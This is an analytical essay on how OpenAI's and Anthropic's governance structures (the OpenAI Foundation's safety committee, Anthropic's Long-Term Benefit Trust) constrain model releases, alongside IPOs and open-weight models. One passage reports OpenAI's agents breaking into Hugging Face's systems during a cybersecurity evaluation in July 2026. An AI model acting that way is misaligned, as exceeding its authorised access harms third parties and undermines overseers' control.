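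The pressures that defeated the old board would be stronger now, and the Class N shares cannot make researchers stay. In 2023, more than 750 employees threatened to leave. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's organization chart in *OpenAI*. The company's valuation has risen from $86 billion to $852 billion, and a listing would make it much easier for staff to sell their shares, so a crisis just before it could cost them a lot of money.

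Some directors would also have money at stake. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own equity. It also says that Sierra, the company Taylor runs, is an OpenAI partner. These interests give several people reasons to avoid a fight that might damage OpenAI, though they don't show how anyone would vote.

The Foundation now has far more to lose from firing Altman. Its OpenAI shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. If his dismissal cut the company's value by a quarter, the Foundation would lose about $35 billion, more than 800 times what it gave away that year. A director could honestly believe that keeping Altman served the mission, because the Foundation's future grants depend on the share price.

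The new rules would help the directors get information, which they complained in 2023 that Altman kept from them. Kolter may now attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the information its directors get, including any additional information on safety. The Foundation may also call on the company's staff and technology, and if they disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. A board that used these rights early could build a much better case than Sutskever's memo did. It would still have to persuade the staff, which formal control over the company's board would not do.

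### Whether the nonprofit has used its powers

The Foundation has not publicly removed a company director or dismissed an executive against the company's wishes. Its safety committee has been more active. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

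This is the best evidence that the nonprofit still restrains OpenAI. A delayed release can cost money, and the company accepted the delays. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, does not specify which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. If the company agreed that the models needed more work, the delays show that the review process works, but not that the committee can hold back a model the company wants to release.

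Delay is also a much easier power to use than firing the chief executive, as the 2023 board did. It doesn't threaten anyone's job or require a new chief executive, and the company can still earn the money later. The committee might therefore succeed where the old board failed, at least in smaller disputes.

Altman normally decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but its members are part-time directors who depend on others to tell them what is happening.

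In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never meant to do, but his description is still odd because the charity has a committee that can stop the company's products.

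Meanwhile, OpenAI repeatedly reorganized its safety work. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four teams dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety and that other teams had taken over some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness groups' research (Lopatto and Field, 2026), so dissolving a team doesn't necessarily mean less safety work. But he also named Preparedness among the working teams in May, and according to the report card, OpenAI dissolved it shortly before the worst safety failure in the company's history.

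In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models, but its wider authority over safety practices in "model development and deployment" covered the tests. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this or earlier failures. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and in August the company announced that it would slow training while adopting new safeguards.

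The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. That rating seems fair, but the public evidence doesn't support a harsher one. A company can make a bad safety decision for reasons other than money, and the evidence doesn't show what the people involved were considering. It does suggest that a committee with a strong veto can be of little use if it hears about a problem too late.

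California's attorney general began investigating the break-in, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The suit's central allegation is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit lets a court examine OpenAI's conduct whether or not the Foundation's directors act.

### The dispute over what the charity gave up

In criticizing the recapitalization, the *OpenAI Report Card* grants that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control but says it missed their intent, because nearly the same people govern the charity and the company. The report card concludes that expecting such a board to put the mission ahead of profits was "never realistic".

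The same report card claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, which is a weaker complaint than the one about overlapping boards. OpenAI did drop the word from a mission statement, but its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity is still in force, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on this point.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, takes a middle position. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also thought outsiders would find it very hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

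The argument about money is over the old limits on investors' returns. If an early investor's $10 million grew to $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received $2 billion of that under the 2019 rules. Now the investor keeps all of it. In exchange, the nonprofit's ordinary stake rose from about 2 percent to 26 percent. That is a good trade if OpenAI does fairly well. But if OpenAI builds AGI and becomes far more valuable than any company in history, which is the case the founders had in mind, the old arrangement could have been worth much more to the public. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the full calculation, because the company has not disclosed all the old caps or the details of the warrant.

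OpenAI's leaders defended the recapitalization by saying it would create one of the best-resourced charities in the world, and they were right about that. A tax filing reported in December 2026 valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave about $41 million in 2025 and has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, as IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported. The $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of its assets. American private foundations must pay out roughly 5 percent a year, but that rule doesn't bind the OpenAI Foundation.

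The money could do a great deal of good, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about control. The December 2024 plan roughly proposed making the nonprofit a rich grant-maker with no say over OpenAI.

Musk v. Altman might have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk argued Altman and Brockman had abandoned the mission in order to enrich insiders, and that he sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the recapitalization and the removal of both men. Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses on a single day, including David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

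Altman rejected the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to even wrap my head around that framing" and reports his argument that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money. OpenAI also called Musk's lawsuit an attempt to hurt a competitor of his own AI company.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The court never decided whether anyone had breached a charitable trust, so the verdict supports neither Musk's account of the recapitalization nor OpenAI's.

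### The planned share listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted an analyst who said the company had few other places to find the enormous capital it needed. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety and alignment work and saying it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Brockman said in November he expected the company to be ready in 2027.

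Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the memorandum ties that control to the Class N shares, regardless of who owns the other shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the safety committee's separate contract, will survive the listing. Aguilar and Bracy want the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI spell out the risks to investors before the listing. Their request is reasonable, because buyers would be paying a price based on a valuation that could reach $1 trillion for part of a company whose directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety.

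## Anthropic and open-source AI: the exceptions the column named

Anthropic reached the stock market before OpenAI. It went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). OpenAI's directors had approached Anthropic about a merger in 2023. Roose's description of Anthropic as a vestige of "the old era of A.I." is easier to test now that the company has public shareholders.

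Roose credited Anthropic only with being a public benefit corporation. That status alone is a weak protection, because it leaves shareholders as the only people who can replace the directors. Anthropic's stronger protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors. The column doesn't mention the trust, although the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) had described it a month earlier. In fairness to Roose, the trustees could then choose only one of the five directors.

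### How the Trust works

Anthropic's case for the Trust starts with the harm a company can do to outsiders. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but people harmed by a factory's pollution or a dangerous AI model usually have no contract with the company responsible, so they can't make its prices reflect the damage. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which gives directors a strong incentive to put shareholders first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company in effect created "a different kind of stockholder" that would hold directors to the public purpose.

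The Trust has up to five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so under the published rules neither founders nor investors vote on new ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees and a vacancy in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

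None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is known mainly for that work, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of shares. The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share.

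| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9 percent of general shareholder votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes, including elections for three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |
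| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' 50.1 percent voting share lets them win any ordinary shareholder vote on which they agree, but they can't use it to fill the Trust's four seats. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose their share once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

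Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But because the Trust was an experiment, the company also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority increased as the Trust gained power.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, approves of this "kill switch". His paper with Idan Reiter compares Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would stop licensing its Israeli distributor. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes. Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety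 mission Wall Street can veto* that trustees who can lose their power have a reason to back off before a dispute escalates that far.

When Fried said this in June, investors controlled the switch. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Public investors, with at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, appear unable to overrule it without the founders. The switch may therefore still restrain the trustees, but it now protects the people who run Anthropic more than it protects public investors.

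### Who could remove Amodei or stop a release

Anthropic's board chooses the chief executive. The Trust's four appointees would be a majority of the seven directors, so they could presumably dismiss Dario Amodei over the objections of every founder and investor. If the appointees refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. But some board decisions require a supermajority, according to Gioino's account of the Fried and Reiter paper. If firing the chief executive is one of them, four votes would not be enough. Even if dismissed, Amodei could stay on as a director, because the Trust has no say over the other three seats.

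In October 2026 the Trust was badly placed for such a fight. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. The Trust's remaining appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell. Investors had elected the directors on the other side, Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

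Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, and Amodei would plainly have had one in a vote on his own job. But a three-three vote would have fallen short of the majority needed to remove him. The trustees could have prevented a tie by filling the empty seat. They left it empty for about five months, which suggests they weren't expecting a confrontation.

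Even a full set of Trust directors could face the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could also change the Trust by vote. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust's purpose was to act against people with enormous incentives, and that its governing agreement could easily leave it too weak to do so. That agreement was still not public in October 2026, according to loops.

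It is less clear who could stop a release. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Releasing a model could count as either a decision of consequence or ordinary business. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on such questions.

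Worried trustees would therefore have to act through the directors, who could order management to hold the model back. The trustees could advise the directors and replace any who refused. This might work in a dispute that lasted months, but a release can happen in days. The company must warn the Trust before certain major actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. But transferring a model to another organization is different from selling access to it, so the duty may not cover an ordinary release. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

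Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Concern about their independence has faded a little, since only Shah remains from the original five. The arrangement still depends on the trustees' character, and on the founders' character too.

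### Commercial pressure and the training delay

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not competitors did. This is the strongest evidence for Roose's view of the company. Such commitments matter most when keeping them would mean losing money or a lead over rivals, and without them any later pause depends on management's judgment at the time.

The Trust probably could not have blocked the change through the board. Parallax's *The Trust*, from an anonymous website, dates the decision to 24 February, seven weeks before Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's appointees a majority. The trustees may have agreed with the change anyway.

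Anthropic also has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to a 2 November securities filing that Fortune reported on in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments would equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic is growing fast and won't need that long, but it needs to keep growing, and it earns no revenue from a model it holds back.

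Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares around the listing and still has an agreement to provide another $10 billion if certain conditions are met, while Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. Google has no votes, but it can still have influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023 without a vote.

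On 18 November, the day before the listing, a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

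The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of which criticism they shared. The charge that Anthropic is racing has better support. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's prospectus makes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

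Anthropic answers that it has to compete to improve the industry, because safety research needs the most advanced models and only a commercially successful company can afford them. Amodei also argues that good practices spread through a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He says Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, but objects that its example also pushes rivals to race toward superintelligence. A company in second place could set the same standards.

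Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, called for slower progress across the industry. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the paragraph on the delay, which gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

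The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, added that this was probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei and the forecasters could both be right. He was describing how the delay would hurt Anthropic in its race with competitors, while they were estimating its benefit to everyone else, and a company can give up a good part of its lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

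Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The forecasters thought that if Anthropic kept this up, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, more than the training delay would. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

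Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but the delay evidently did not cause an investor revolt that the Trust had to resist.

Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, and his paragraph about it mentions neither the Trust nor the board. The directors may well have approved it, but the public evidence suggests that management made the decision. The delay therefore shows that people running a large AI company can still choose caution when it means giving something up. It is much weaker evidence that the company's governance can force caution on managers who don't want it, which is what Roose doubted.

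### Founder control and Roose's two teams

Anthropic's founders don't fit neatly on either of Roose's teams. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and together they hold about a tenth of the company. But each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake, and their control doesn't depend on keeping it, because Class F shares carry the votes. According to the prospectus, the investors who supplied most of the money "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

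Investors have therefore not taken formal control of Anthropic. The cautious outsiders whom the Trust was supposed to represent don't control it either, at least while the founders stay. The people in charge believe that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade and that companies are building it too fast. Roose's closing line about utopians in the driver's seat describes them better than his headline does.

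Roose was more accurate in calling such companies vestiges. According to Gioino's article on the Fried and Reiter paper, only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission this kind of power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sutskever and Murati did not copy the model at their own companies.

### Open models

The open-source movement has survived too, though large companies now make many of its best models. Most of these are "open-weight", so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. On 3 December 2026 the leader on one independent index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon, which is also an Anthropic shareholder, released Ergo on 1 December. Once users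 have downloaded a model, its maker can't cut them off or take the weights back. But they still depend on companies for new models, and those companies decide what to build and what to publish. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training data, and Alibaba kept the weights of its new Qwen4-Max to itself.
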